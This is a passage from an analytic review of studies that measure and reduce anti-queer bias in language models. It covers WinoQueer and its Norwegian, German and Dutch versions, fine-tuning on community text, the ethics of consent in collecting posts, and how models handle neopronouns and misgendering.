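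The bug may also have affected the Norwegian results, which Bergstrand and Gambäck published two months before the correction. The three autoregressive models they tested average 78.0, and the two masked models average 53.7. If they reused the original code for autoregressive models, the bug could account for some of that gap.

### What a score of 66.5 means

A score of 66.5 means that the sentence about the queer person had the higher probability, by any margin, in about two thirds of the pairs. The developers interpret their average as meaning that models associate the stereotypes with queer people about twice as often as with straight people. Readers could easily mistake this for a claim about what models write.

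Suppose a model gives each of two stereotypes a probability of 0.0011 about queer people and 0.0010 about straight people. It gives a third stereotype a probability of 0.001 about queer people and 0.010 about straight people. The model prefers the sentence about queer people in two of the three pairs, so it scores 66.7. But if it wrote these sentences as often as the probabilities imply, it would apply the stereotypes to straight people almost four times as often (0.0120 against 0.0032). The score also doesn't measure whether the model would write any of the sentences in practice, because it compares two probabilities that may both be very small.

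Morch and Braun tried to capture the strength of a preference with what they call a soft score. If *s*₁ is the log-probability of the stereotypical sentence and *s*₂ that of the comparison sentence, the soft score is

100 × *s*₂ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂).

For the masked model in the bisexual example, the soft score is 8.05 / (7.13 + 8.05), or 53.0. The model assigns the shared words two and a half times the probability in the sentence about bisexual people, yet this score looks nearly neutral. The soft score also depends on length. If both sentences had extra words with a combined log-probability of −13, the model would still favour the stereotype by a factor of 2.5, but the soft score would fall to 51.1. A plain average of *s*₁ − *s*₂ would avoid both problems.

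The soft scores for the translated pairs also seem to be wrong. BLOOM-560m, for example, has a soft score of 92.3 for transgender people. By the formula, the log-probability of a typical comparison sentence would have to be about twelve times that of the stereotypical one, which is implausible for two sentences that differ by one word. The soft scores for the survey pairs are mostly between 40 and 65, as expected.

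How offensive a stereotype is doesn't affect the score either, so a model could improve its score by no longer favouring mild stereotypes while still favouring vicious ones. For *WinoQueer-NL*, Beuk and Spanakis (2026) had queer Dutch speakers rate each stereotype from −1 (not at all offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive), then checked whether models favoured the more offensive stereotypes more strongly. In all 13 models the correlation was below 0.12 in size, so offensiveness explained less than 1.5% of the variation. Offensiveness might still have an effect, because most stereotypes were rated around 3, and a correlation is hard to detect when one variable hardly varies.

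The scores are less precise than the large number of pairs suggests, because the 45,540 pairs reuse the same 177 predicates. If the pairs were independent, the margin of error on a score near 50 would be about half a point. In the extreme case where all pairs with the same predicate gave the same result, and each predicate had equal weight, the margin would be about seven points. The true margin is probably somewhere in between. Beuk and Spanakis give no confidence intervals for this reason, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from small differences.

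### The Norwegian, German and Dutch benchmarks

The Norwegian team surveyed 34 queer people through seven organisations and wrote 283 pairs from scratch, such as "Being queer is a choice" and "Being straight is a choice". Some identities have very few pairs. Only two pairs are about polyamorous people, so a model can only score 0, 50 or 100 for that group.

Morch and Braun translated all of WinoQueer with Google Translate and then had to correct 64% of the pairs. It had translated "queer" as *seltsam* (strange) about 8,000 times and "straight" as *gerade* (not bent) about 10,000 times. They also surveyed 103 queer German speakers, who reported 430 experiences of bias. From the answers, they wrote 387 new pairs. Common themes were that being queer is a phase or a sign of confusion (27 mentions) and that people are only queer because of the media, trends or a wish for attention (20 mentions).

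Beuk and Spanakis combined the two approaches. They translated WinoQueer's templates and predicates separately, had four queer native speakers check the results, and dropped six predicates as a result, including "are groomers" and "are snowflakes", which have no natural Dutch equivalent. They then surveyed 43 queer Dutch speakers on whether the remaining 171 stereotypes were familiar in the Netherlands, with six to nine people rating each. They removed 26 that too few people recognised and added 22 that respondents contributed, such as having blue hair or constantly changing pronouns.

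| Benchmark | People surveyed | Sentence pairs | Models | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (corrected) | 295 | 45,540 | 20 | 66.5 |
| Norwegian | 34 | 283 | 5 | 68.3 |
| German, translated | No new survey | 45,540 | 8 | 49.3 |
| German, from survey | 103 | 387 | 8 | 56.3 |
| Dutch | 43 | 42,906 | 13 | 50.5 |

The teams tested different models and used different names, predicates and labels, so their results don't show that Dutch models are less biased than English ones. Beuk and Spanakis say that only a controlled experiment could separate the effects of language, culture and the way each team built its dataset.

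The two German datasets allow a better comparison, because Morch and Braun ran the same eight models on both. They suggest that the survey pairs scored higher partly because translation loses the idioms in which a model learned a stereotype. German BERT fits this explanation. Its score rose from 56.4 on the translated pairs to 83.0 on the survey pairs, while multilingual BERT's slipped from 58.4 to 56.3. But XLM-RoBERTa's fell from 48.9 to 30.2. With only eight models and such varied changes, the average rise of seven points could easily be due to chance. Two of the models, GPT-2 and OPT-350m, were also trained mostly on English text, so their scores on German sentences probably mean little.

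The Dutch data offer little support for the cultural explanation. When Beuk and Spanakis scored the models on only the 22 stereotypes that Dutch respondents had contributed, the scores for individual identities were more extreme, but the overall pattern was the same as in the full dataset. Community surveys are still worth doing because they show which stereotypes people face, but it's not clear that they change the scores in a predictable direction.

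### Averages that hide opposite results

An average near 50 can hide large differences between identities. The Dutch average is 50.5, but the scores for individual identities, averaged over the 13 models, range from 37.0 for gay people to 79.0 for nonbinary people.

| Identity | German, translated | German, from survey | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary | 68.7 | 35.7 | 79.0 |
| Transgender | 64.6 | 63.5 | 74.0 |
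| Pansexual | 46.6 | 66.1 | 60.1 |
| Bisexual | 44.7 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Lesbian | 42.9 | 59.6 | 54.6 |
| Asexual | 47.6 | 63.5 | 50.7 |
| LGBTQ | 39.6 | 56.7 | 45.8 |
| Queer | 51.0 | 66.6 | 40.4 |
| Gay | 56.4 | 58.2 | 37.0 |

Individual models are more extreme. In Dutch, Llama-3.2-1B scores 96.4 for nonbinary people and 5.9 for gay people. Its overall Dutch score is 40.2, which, taken alone, suggests that it slightly favours queer people. That score would not help someone decide whether to use the model in a service for nonbinary teenagers.

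The overall Dutch average is low partly because "LGBTQ" and "queer", which have low scores, account for 48% of the pairs. If each identity counts equally, the average rises to 55.6. Scores vary less between identities in English. The highest corrected score, for asexual people, is 75.9, about 16 points above the lowest, while the gap in Dutch is 42 points.

Morch and Braun conclude that bias against transgender and nonbinary people is consistently the strongest. This is true of their translated pairs, but not of their survey pairs. In the survey pairs, nonbinary people have the lowest average of the nine identities, and both "queer" and "pansexual" score higher than "transgender". The survey contains different stereotypes about nonbinary people, so both results could be correct. A safer conclusion is that transgender people score above 60 in all three datasets.

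### When the comparison word decides the score

The word "cis" may also explain the high scores for transgender and nonbinary people in the translated German and Dutch datasets. These datasets always compare the specific labels "transgender" and "nonbinary" with "cis" or "cisgender", but never use those comparisons for sexual orientation labels. In both languages, "cis" is also the name of the musical note C sharp. If a model gives a low probability to words about people after "cis", the comparison sentence will get a low probability whatever the stereotype is, and the score will rise.

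This can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scores 80.9 for nonbinary people and only 23.5 for transgender people in Dutch, even though the comparison words are the same. Still, Beuk and Spanakis acknowledge that their scores may partly reflect how common or natural the comparison words are. Leaving the label out of the calculation doesn't solve this, because the label still affects the probability of every word after it.

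*PRIDE* (Menke and Hagendorff, 2025) extended WinoQueer with short and colloquial labels and tested three models with seven to eight billion parameters. The score often changed dramatically with the label, even between labels for the same identity.

| Model | Full label | Score | Short label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | pansexual | 94.4 | pan | 20.5 |
| Gemma 7B | demisexual | 99.6 | demi | 26.8 |
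| Gemma 7B | asexual | 67.9 | ace | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | homosexual | 96.2 | homo | 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | bisexual | 76.7 | bi | 64.1 |

Gemma scores as strongly biased against people called "pansexual" and strongly biased in favour of those called "pan", probably because the model often doesn't treat "pan" as an identity. The word usually means a cooking pot, an ambiguity that Menke and Hagendorff mention as a limitation. Some of the difference could be genuine, because people use "homosexual" and "gay" in different kinds of text, but the score on a test of attitudes towards a group shouldn't change by 74 points when the group's name is shortened.

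Bergstrand and Gambäck object to the comparison words for a different reason. People rarely write "heterosexual" or "cisgender" except when they are also discussing queer people, as the C4 audit's high removal score for "heterosexual" suggests. In a large Norwegian corpus, they counted 5,874 uses of words for heterosexual people and 69,188 uses of words for gay and lesbian people. A model may therefore associate "heterosexual" with the same hostile debates as "homosexual". If so, comparing the two would understate the bias, because the relevant comparison is with the millions of sentences about straight people that never mention their sexuality.

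This problem has no easy fix. A test could compare "Daniel is gay and confused" with "Daniel is confused", which is closer to how people write about straight men, but the sentences would then differ in length and structure, making it harder to attribute a difference in probability to the identity.

### Adding the opposite of the stereotype

*The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, October 2026) goes further and questions whether a single pair can show the direction of a bias. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average log-probability per token of "are good at math" was −3.15 after "Boys" and −2.82 after "Girls". On its own, this pair suggests that the model associates girls with being good at maths. But when the researchers changed "good" to "bad", the figures were −3.26 and −2.78, which suggests that the model also associates girls with being bad at maths.

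The likely explanation is that the model finds both phrases more probable after "Girls" for reasons that have nothing to do with ability. Stepanova and colleagues therefore subtract one comparison from the other:

(−3.15 − (−2.82)) − (−3.26 − (−2.78)) = −0.33 + 0.48 = 0.15.

The positive result means that the model links boys to being good rather than bad at maths slightly more than it does girls. This matches the familiar stereotype, although the first pair alone gave the opposite result.

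The same method would correct the invented autoregressive example, in which "All bisexual people are confused" was three times as likely as its counterpart only because "people" is so likely after "bisexual". If the model gave "certain" the same probability in both sentences, "All bisexual people are certain" would be six times as likely as its counterpart. Dividing three by six gives 0.5, which correctly shows that the model associates confusion less with bisexual people than with straight people.

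Stepanova and colleagues found such contradictions for 17–30% of the stereotypes they tested, using nine model versions and four languages. They did not test WinoQueer, so it is unknown how many of its pairs have the same problem. Most stereotypes kept their direction, so a single pair still provides some evidence, though it is unreliable.

Contradictory results can also be informative. If a model assigns a higher probability to both "gay people are weak" and "gay people are strong" than to the same statements about straight people, it may have learned that writers tend to generalise about gay people. That would be a form of narrow portrayal, even though the result isn't evidence of either stereotype.

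Their second measure addresses the cancelling of opposite biases. It uses mutual information, which here measures how much knowing the group helps to predict which of the two attributes follows. For each group *g*, it first turns the log-probabilities of the stereotype (*x*) and its opposite (*y*) into a share:

*q* = e^*x* / (e^*x* + e^*y*).

For boys, the share for "good at math" is 0.527, and for girls it is 0.490. The measure is 0 if all groups have the same share and can be at most 1. Here it is about 0.001, so the association is extremely weak. Because the measure has no plus or minus sign, a strong bias against nonbinary people and a strong bias in favour of gay people would both raise the average instead of cancelling out. But it can't show which group the stereotype is associated with, so researchers need the signed measure as well.

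Adapting WinoQueer to this design would take some work, because some of its stereotypes, such as "is just a porn category", don't have an obvious opposite the way "are unhappy" does. The new measures are also only moderately stable. When Stepanova and colleagues ranked stereotypes by strength using two different sets of paraphrases, the rankings correlated at roughly 0.6 to 0.7. WinoQueer's results could be unstable in the same way because it uses fixed templates.

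### Scores below 50

A score below 50 means that, for most of the statements, the model assigns a higher probability to the version about straight or cisgender people. Nobody has established whether this is good, bad or neutral. WinoQueer's developers point out that some of the statements are offensive about anyone, while others lose their force when they concern straight people. For example, the claim that being gay is a choice has been used to justify conversion therapy, but the same claim about being straight has not.

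Seven of the 13 Dutch models score below 50 overall, and fine-tuning on queer text can also push models below 50. A lower score isn't necessarily better. Llama-3.2-1B's 5.9 for gay people could be a good result, but it could equally mean that the model treats "hetero" as the more natural word in these sentences, or that it has learned to avoid negative statements about gay people specifically. A score of 5.9 is as far from 50 as 94.1 is, so it calls for the same kind of investigation.

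### Newer and larger models

The results for newer models are mostly for small ones. For Menke and Hagendorff's three models, all from 2024, the average of the gender identity and sexual orientation scores is about 73 for Llama 3 8B, 83 for Mistral 7B and 70 for Gemma 7B. These scores are higher than the corrected English average of 66.5, but the additional labels make a direct comparison unreliable. Menke and Hagendorff also state that a score above 50 means the model prefers the sentence with the *dominant* identity, which reverses WinoQueer's definition. This is probably a mistake, since they interpret high scores as bias against queer people throughout.

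*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) tested preference-trained models on 15,600 WinoQueer pairs about transgender and nonbinary people. Scores ranged from 50.7 for a version of Pythia 2.8B to 91.5 for a version of Llama 13B, so preference training doesn't guarantee a neutral score.

The largest model that any of these studies scored on WinoQueer or a version of it is Llama 13B, a model from 2023. The Dutch study includes more recent models, such as Phi-4-mini, but these have fewer than four billion parameters. One obstacle is that scoring a model on WinoQueer requires its probability for every shared word in a sentence the researcher supplies, and companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide these probabilities. Researchers could score large open-weight models the same way if they had enough computing power. For closed chatbots, they have to judge what the model writes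 instead.

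## Fine-tuning on text by and about queer people

Felkner and colleagues, who developed WinoQueer, also tried to lower models' WinoQueer scores by training the models further on text about queer people. In their 2022 pilot, they hypothesised that text a community writes about itself counters stereotypes better than text outsiders write about it. They reasoned that queer people discuss themselves with more nuance and compassion than mainstream news media do.

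Further training might help by making a stereotyped word relatively less frequent in the training data. In the neighbour corpus, a developer could add 40 sentences about gay neighbours, none containing "flamboyant", and lower that word's share from 16 in 40 sentences to 16 in 80 without deleting anything. Fine-tuning also costs far less than pretraining a new model.

### QueerTwitter and QueerNews

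For the 2023 study, Felkner and colleagues built two corpora, both covering January 2015 to September 2022. QueerTwitter contains 4,339,205 tweets, and QueerNews contains 118,894 articles from US national news media. Each has about 4.1 million sentences.

The researchers found the tweets by searching for the bill numbers of legislation that would restrict transgender people's rights, and for hashtags that its opponents used, such as #KillTheBill. They then added hashtags that often appeared alongside these, including event hashtags such as #lesbianvisibilityday. The bill-related terms returned too few news articles, so for QueerNews they also searched for general words such as "gay" and "lesbian". In the pilot, they had removed hashtags that mainly advertised pornography but kept other sexually explicit ones, to avoid silencing queer users as C4's blocklist did.

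The paper describes the tweets as written by community members and the news as written by non-members, but the searches couldn't establish either. A supportive parent or a hostile politician could tweet the same bill number, and some journalists are queer. The tweets are also shorter and more informal than the news, and they focus more on transgender legislation. If the tweets work better, that could be because of genre or topic rather than authorship. A cleaner test would compare texts by queer and non-queer people in the same genre and on the same subject.

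### Results for 16 models

Felkner and colleagues fine-tuned 16 of their 20 models, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each, one on QueerNews and one on QueerTwitter, with a single pass through each corpus. Masked models learned to predict hidden words, and the others learned to predict the next word. The training included no labels marking sentences as stereotypes and no instructions about what to avoid.

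The coding error described earlier affected only the autoregressive models. These are some of the results for the others:

| Model | Before | After news | After tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, uncased | 74.5 | 45.7 | 41.1 |
| BERT-base, cased | 64.4 | 61.7 | 57.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 71.1 | 57.2 | 58.5 |
| ALBERT-xxl | 55.9 | 55.0 | 50.7 |
| BART-base | 79.8 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

The effect varies a great deal even between similar models. The two versions of BERT-base differ mainly in whether they distinguish capital letters, yet fine-tuning on the tweets lowered one version's score by 33 points and the other's by seven.

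Felkner and colleagues reported that scores across all 16 models fell by an average of 8.07 points after fine-tuning on news and 12.60 after fine-tuning on tweets. Those averages include the five autoregressive models that the coding error affected. The other eleven give a more reliable estimate, with average falls of 10.3 points for news and 15.2 for tweets.

| Average over the eleven models | Before | After news | After tweets |
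|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 68.3 | 58.0 | 53.1 |
| Distance from 50 | 18.3 | 8.8 | 7.1 |

Some imbalance remained after fine-tuning on tweets. The eleven scores averaged 53.1, close to the balanced score of 50, but they ranged from 41.1 to 70.3, and three were below 50. Their average distance from 50 fell by about 60%.

The choice of measure also affects how well the results support the main hypothesis. For these eleven models, tweets did better than news by about five points on the average score but by less than two points on distance from 50. Uncased BERT-base, for example, ended about four points from 50 after news and nine points after tweets. Tweets worked clearly better if scores below 50 are harmless, but only slightly better if they are as much a fault as scores above 50. The pilot was also inconclusive, since tweets lowered BERT-base's score slightly more than news did, while news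 did slightly better for BERT-large.

### What the lower scores might mean

No model received the same amount of training on text unrelated to queer people, so the results do not show how much of the fall came from the subject matter and how much would have followed from further training on any tweets or news. The slang experiment in *SLAyiNG* also lacks this comparison.

The scores could also fall without any change in the stereotypes. In the invented autoregressive example, "people" had a probability of 0.30 after "bisexual" but 0.05 after "straight". In queer-themed text, "straight" mostly describes people. If training on that text raised the 0.05 to 0.20 and changed nothing else, the sentence about bisexual people would go from three times as likely as its counterpart to three quarters as likely, and the pair would no longer count as a stereotypical preference. But the model would be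 just as likely as before to call bisexual people confused. Nobody has tested how much of the fall comes from changes like this. Scoring each stereotype together with its opposite, as the previous section described, would help to distinguish them from changes in the stereotypes.

Felkner and colleagues also found that fine-tuning worked best on stereotypes about LGBTQ people in general and much less well for smaller groups, including nonbinary and asexual people. Training on tweets slightly raised the average bias score for nonbinary people, and training on news worked better than training on tweets for the "queer", nonbinary and asexual groups. Not every model improved, and BLOOM-560m scored worse overall after training on news. They suggest labelling the training text by identity and balancing it. This seems sensible because a general search for queer topics will mostly find text about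 the largest groups.

### QueerNews on larger models

Menke and Hagendorff used QueerNews to fine-tune the three models they had scored on their extended WinoQueer. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, here about 0.04% of the total. One pass through the corpus took about 25 hours on four high-end graphics processors.

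| Model | Gender identity, before | Gender identity, after | Sexual orientation, before | Sexual orientation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.8 | 58.8 | 70.5 | 43.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.8 | 44.1 | 79.4 | 44.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 74.9 | 21.1 | 65.2 | 33.8 |

These are large changes for so little training, and they show the method can shift bigger models than those in the 2023 study. But Gemma ended further from 50 than it started on both sets. Its score for "demisexual" went from 99.6 to 1.9. Menke and Hagendorff acknowledge over-correction in Gemma and suggest that better training settings might reduce it. Llama's score for "transgender" also rose from 80.5 to 84.7, an increase not visible in the averages.

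Mistral's scores, which seem to show the clearest success, may be misleading. The share of "neutral" results, a term the paper doesn't define, rose from almost zero to about a third. If "neutral" means that both sentences in a pair had the same score, and such ties count as non-stereotypical, Mistral still preferred the stereotype in 66–70% of the remaining pairs.

Training a short artificial prefix for each prompt, instead of adding weights to the model, had little consistent effect.

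### The German trial

In 2026, Morch and Braun fine-tuned eight models that they had scored in German. They collected 2,770 posts from 11 servers of Mastodon, a decentralised social network, and kept 2,208 after removing sexually explicit posts and automatic messages. They added articles on queer topics from the last six years of *taz*, a left-leaning newspaper that regards itself as queer-friendly. The combined corpus has 4.9 million words, and they trained each model on it for three passes.

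Every model was trained on both community posts and journalism, so the trial can't show which works better. It mostly tests journalism, since the posts would make up less than 5% of the corpus even if they averaged 100 words.

| Average over eight models | Translated pairs | Survey pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score | −1.3 | −9.6 |
| Distance from 50, before | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| Distance from 50, after | 9.5 | 9.8 |

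After this training, the average score on the pairs translated from WinoQueer barely changed, but individual models' scores moved further from 50, the balanced score, in both directions. On the pairs from the German survey, the average fell by about ten points and the models' scores moved somewhat closer to 50. The survey result may be more relevant to German speakers, but it is based on only 387 pairs.

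Individual results were erratic. For the model XLM-MLM, the translated score rose by 39.6 points for asexual people and by 27.2 for transgender people. For BLOOM-560m, the score fell by 56.7 points for transgender people but rose by 40.8 for lesbians. On the survey pairs, XLM-RoBERTa's score rose by 14.2 points, from 30.2 to 44.4, which was an improvement because it brought the score closer to balance.

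Some of the printed overall changes on the translated pairs are also doubtful. The printed figure for XLM-MLM is a rise of 17.2 points, but averaging its results for each identity, weighted by the number of pairs, gives a rise of 7.7. The conclusion still holds when all eight models are recalculated this way. The average change stays almost the same, and the distance from 50 after training is 8.3 instead of 9.5.

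There is no comparable result for Dutch, because Beuk and Spanakis left the reduction of bias to future work.

### Norwegian scores that missed a change in behaviour

The Norwegian study is the most informative about what paired-sentence scores leave out, because Bergstrand and Gambäck measured both those scores and what the models wrote. They fine-tuned two masked models, NB-BERT and NorBERT, on 1,959 documents from the Norwegian Colossal Corpus. They took at most 50 documents for each queer term to keep common identities from dominating. They also included 100 documents with gendered pronouns replaced by the neutral *hen*.

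The fine-tuning text came from a corpus that both models had already trained on, not from the queer community. Bergstrand and Gambäck found that this corpus links queer terms with slurs and paedophilia. The fine-tuning mainly gave rare identities more weight.

Each model completed 490 sentences, such as "Trans women dream of ...", before and after fine-tuning, and the researchers judged by hand whether each completion was harmful. The percentages leave out nonsensical completions.

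| | NB-BERT, before | NB-BERT, after | NorBERT, before | NorBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired-sentence score | 56.2 | 56.9 | 51.2 | 51.6 |
| Harmful completions | 13.0% | 4.8% | 10.2% | 14.1% |

After fine-tuning, NB-BERT's harmful completions fell by nearly two thirds, while NorBERT's rose by more than a third. NorBERT produced words such as "slave" and "prostitutes" more often, and NB-BERT less often. The paired-sentence scores hardly moved, so a researcher who relied on them would have concluded that the training had no effect.

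Two models are too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers judged the completions themselves. Completing a template is also very different from real use. But the result is still a serious problem for the English and German studies, which measured success only with paired sentences. If harmful completions can change this much while the score doesn't, even a large drop in the score is weak evidence that a model writes about queer people any better.

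### One downstream test

The 2022 pilot by Felkner and colleagues is the only one of these studies to include a test of performance on a separate language task, coreference resolution. This means working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing, such as whether "she" is the doctor or the patient. Felkner and colleagues fine-tuned four BERT-type models on queer tweets or news, then trained them for coreference and compared them with versions trained without the queer text.

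The researchers were partly checking for catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out earlier abilities, and they found little sign of it. The largest loss was 1.8 points on a 100-point accuracy measure, for BERT-base after fine-tuning on tweets, and most losses were under one point.

They also expected the queer text to narrow the gap between the models' accuracy on "she" and on "he". They measured the gap as a ratio, with 1 meaning equal accuracy. The ratio started between 0.95 and 0.97 and stayed the same or fell by up to 0.02 after fine-tuning, so the gap tended to widen slightly. The changes may be noise, but they don't support the idea that lowering a model's bias score makes it perform a task more fairly.

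The test checked for side effects more than for benefits, because it did not measure how well the models handle text about queer people, such as whether they can follow a story about two husbands or a person who uses "they". None of the fine-tuning studies shows that an application treated queer people better afterwards.

Coreference is a narrow test of general ability, and the later studies, which changed larger models much more drastically, report no such test. They also used base models, and a chatbot built on a fine-tuned base model might not keep the improvement, because preference training can reverse a skew, as it did for gender and occupation in OLMo. The pilot does not report whether the lower bias score survived the coreference training, although it could have tested this.

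Research on remedies is generally scarce. *Queer NLP* (Weber, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 86 papers on queer people and language technology from the main archive of computational linguistics. Only two focused on reducing bias in language models.

### Whose posts, and with whose consent

Studies that use a community's own words don't always report that its members consented. The people who answered the WinoQueer survey gave informed consent and knew that short excerpts would go into a public dataset. For the tweets, Felkner and colleagues followed Twitter's terms and removed identifying information, but they don't describe asking the people who wrote them. In the German study, survey respondents could withdraw at any time, but Morch and Braun describe no consent from the people whose Mastodon posts they collected. These included 203 posts from lsbt.me, a server whose name uses the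 German abbreviation for LGBT.

*Predictive Insights into LGBTQ+ Minority Stress* (2024), which analyses Reddit posts, acknowledges that researchers commonly collect such posts without explicit consent and calls for better communication with LGBTQ+ users.

One reasonable argument for using public posts is that people who tweet under a campaign hashtag usually want an audience. Another is that if their words are left out, models learn about them from other people. But people who tweet to defeat a bill have not necessarily agreed to help train a language model. Their posts also carry greater risks than most text, since a post may reveal someone's sexuality or gender identity, and a trained model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data.

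Sharing a corpus as a list instead of as text respects people's later choices, because a post its author has deleted drops out of later copies, but it doesn't change models that have already trained on the post. It can also make research harder to repeat. When Menke and Hagendorff tried to rebuild the two corpora from their published lists, they could recover only 54% of the news pages. They could not recover QueerTwitter at all, because Twitter had closed its academic access in 2023.

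Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, describe a tension between access and autonomy. One collection in their audit holds recordings of 14 people who don't identify as simply male or female, and anyone who wants to use it must first meet the lead researcher and explain why. Such control may be less necessary for text, which is easier to anonymise than a voice. Common Voice lets anyone donate recordings, but its records list none of its 94,911 speakers as transgender or nonbinary. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026) points to a longstanding lack of trust between queer people and AI developers.

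Weber and colleagues found that research on queer people and language technology rarely involves the people affected, and they call for ways to opt out of such systems. Asking people to opt in before their text is used for fine-tuning would protect them more but yield far less text, and nobody has established how much is needed. Researchers could find out by training copies of one model on progressively smaller samples of QueerNews and checking both each copy's score and what it writes about queer people.

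## Transgender and nonbinary people before and after preference training

Besides containing hostile text, a corpus can harm queer people by containing too little of the language they use, which affects transgender and nonbinary people in particular. Some nonbinary people use neopronouns, which are newer pronouns such as "xe" (as in "xe called" or "I met xem"). Neopronouns are so rare in web text that a model may never learn to use them as pronouns, and may write "he" or "she" instead. Referring to someone with gendered words that don't match their gender is called misgendering.

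Preference training has so far had mixed results in reducing hostility and misgendering, although developers use it to make models more helpful and less harmful.

### How a tokenizer breaks up a rare pronoun

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list. The model learns a separate set of numbers, or vector, for each token. Many popular models use byte-pair encoding, which builds the list from single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, joins them into a new token, and repeats this until the list is full.

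Suppose "h" and "er" occur side by side 50,000 times, "e" and "m" 9,000 times (in words such as "problem"), and "x" and "em" 12 times. If the list has room only for pairs that occur at least 500 times, "her" and "em" become tokens but "xem" does not. The model will always receive "xem" as "x" followed by "em".

Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, found this pattern in Pythia, a family of open research models.

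| Use | Tokens for "she" | Tokens for "xe" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | she | xe |
| Object | her | x + em |
| Possessive before a noun | her | x + ir |
| Possessive on its own | hers | x + irs |
| Reflexive | her + self | x + ir + self |

The forms of "he" and "she" average 1.20 tokens each, while those of nine sets of neopronouns average 1.87. Splitting a pronoun into several tokens makes it harder to learn because the fragments also appear in many unrelated words. The model learns "x" and "em" mostly from those words, and its training data contains few examples of the two together as a pronoun.

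Ovalle and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that they hardly treated "xe" as a pronoun. The models preferred the wrong form of "xe" in 76–80% of test sentences, an error like "hers went to the store". In 85–95%, they preferred an ungrammatical version with a word such as "the" or "those" before the pronoun. Both error rates were between 3% and 24% for "he" and "she".

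The same models misgendered people who use "xe" almost every time. Each test stated a person's pronouns in one sentence and left a gap for a pronoun in the next. The models chose the correct pronoun in 73–97% of cases for "he", 56–76% for "she" and less than 1% for "xe".

Splitting can't be the only cause, because "xe" is a single token and the models still failed to choose it. To find out how much splitting contributes, Ovalle and colleagues gave each form of "xe" its own token. They then fine-tuned the smallest model on Wikipedia biographies in which they replaced 10% of the "he" and "she" pronouns with forms of "xe". For comparison, they trained other copies on the same text with the original tokens. They also tried a lighter method that changes only the token vectors.

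| Fine-tuning | "he" correct | "she" correct | "xe" correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 71.6% | 0.7% |
| Whole model, original tokens | 89.6% | 86.1% | 14.5% |
| Whole model, new tokens | 94.8% | 83.5% | 37.8% |
| Token vectors only, original tokens | 86.5% | 72.9% | 16.8% |
| Token vectors only, new tokens | 85.0% | 72.2% | 53.6% |

The new tokens more than doubled accuracy on "xe" with the same training text, which is good evidence that splitting does harm. The lighter method worked best for "xe" and cut computing time by up to 21.5%, but accuracy on "he" fell by almost 12 points. Even with half of the pronouns replaced, the best result for "xe" was 58.4%. The fix also has to be repeated for each set of neopronouns, and people keep coining new ones.

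### From 8% to almost 100% in two years

Two tests from 2023 set the pattern for later research. One of them, *MISGENDERED*, gives the model a person's pronouns and has it fill a gap, as in "Aamari was very stoic. [gap] rarely showed any emotion." It has ten sentence templates for each of five grammatical forms and uses typically male, typically female and unisex names.

TANGO, which Anaelia Ovalle and colleagues published the same year, has models write freely instead. Some prompts introduce a person and a pronoun, such as "Casey is an American actor and they are known for their roles in film", and the test checks which pronoun the model uses next. Others disclose a gender identity, such as "Alex came out as genderfluid", and the test checks how negative the model's continuation is.

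The models in the original MISGENDERED study averaged 75.9% accuracy on "he" and "she", 31.0% on singular "they" and 7.6% on neopronouns. Showing them a few worked examples beforehand raised neopronoun accuracy to 45–65%. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in July 2025 with five newer models.

| Model | "he" | "they" | "xe" | "xe", after worked examples |
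|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 98.2% | 96.1% | 98.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 94.2% | 71.5% | 97.7% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 64.4% | 55.7% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 24.0% | 46.5% | 92.6% |

The two best models had nearly solved this test, and newer models have since replaced them. DeepSeek-V3's low scores probably have little to do with neopronouns, since it did even worse on "he". Tang and colleagues suggest that it saw too little English in training. But it writes fluent English, so it can almost certainly use "he" and more likely had trouble with the task's format.

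It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from preference training, because the newer models are also larger and were trained on more text. Nobody has compared the same modern model on this test before and after preference training.

Tang and colleagues also reversed the task and asked models to infer a person's gender from a pronoun. They counted only "male" as correct for "he" and only "non-binary" for "xe". This scoring rewards models for assuming that pronouns reveal gender, but a nonbinary person may use "he", for example.

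### Misgendering that a fill-in test misses

In MISGENDERED, the correct pronoun appears just before the gap and there is only one person to keep track of. Both conditions make choosing the right pronoun easier than it is in ordinary writing.

*GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested how seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, use pronouns in German, where nouns for people usually show gender. The models almost always used the right pronoun after masculine and feminine nouns. After gender-neutral nouns, they almost never chose a neopronoun such as *xier* unless an earlier sentence had used it. Even then, accuracy fell sharply once the text mentioned another person with different pronouns, and most errors repeated that person's pronoun. This happened with traditional pronouns too, but accuracy was lower for neopronouns throughout. Mewes and colleagues also cite Vagrant Gautam's 2026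 finding that even reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, barely beat chance on the English version with several people.

People use chatbots to rewrite text more often than to fill gaps. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts as journalism or humour. When the original used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often introduced "he" or "she", usually following stereotypes about names and jobs. In one text, the model changed "they" to "she" for a Mrs. Thompson, except inside a quotation.

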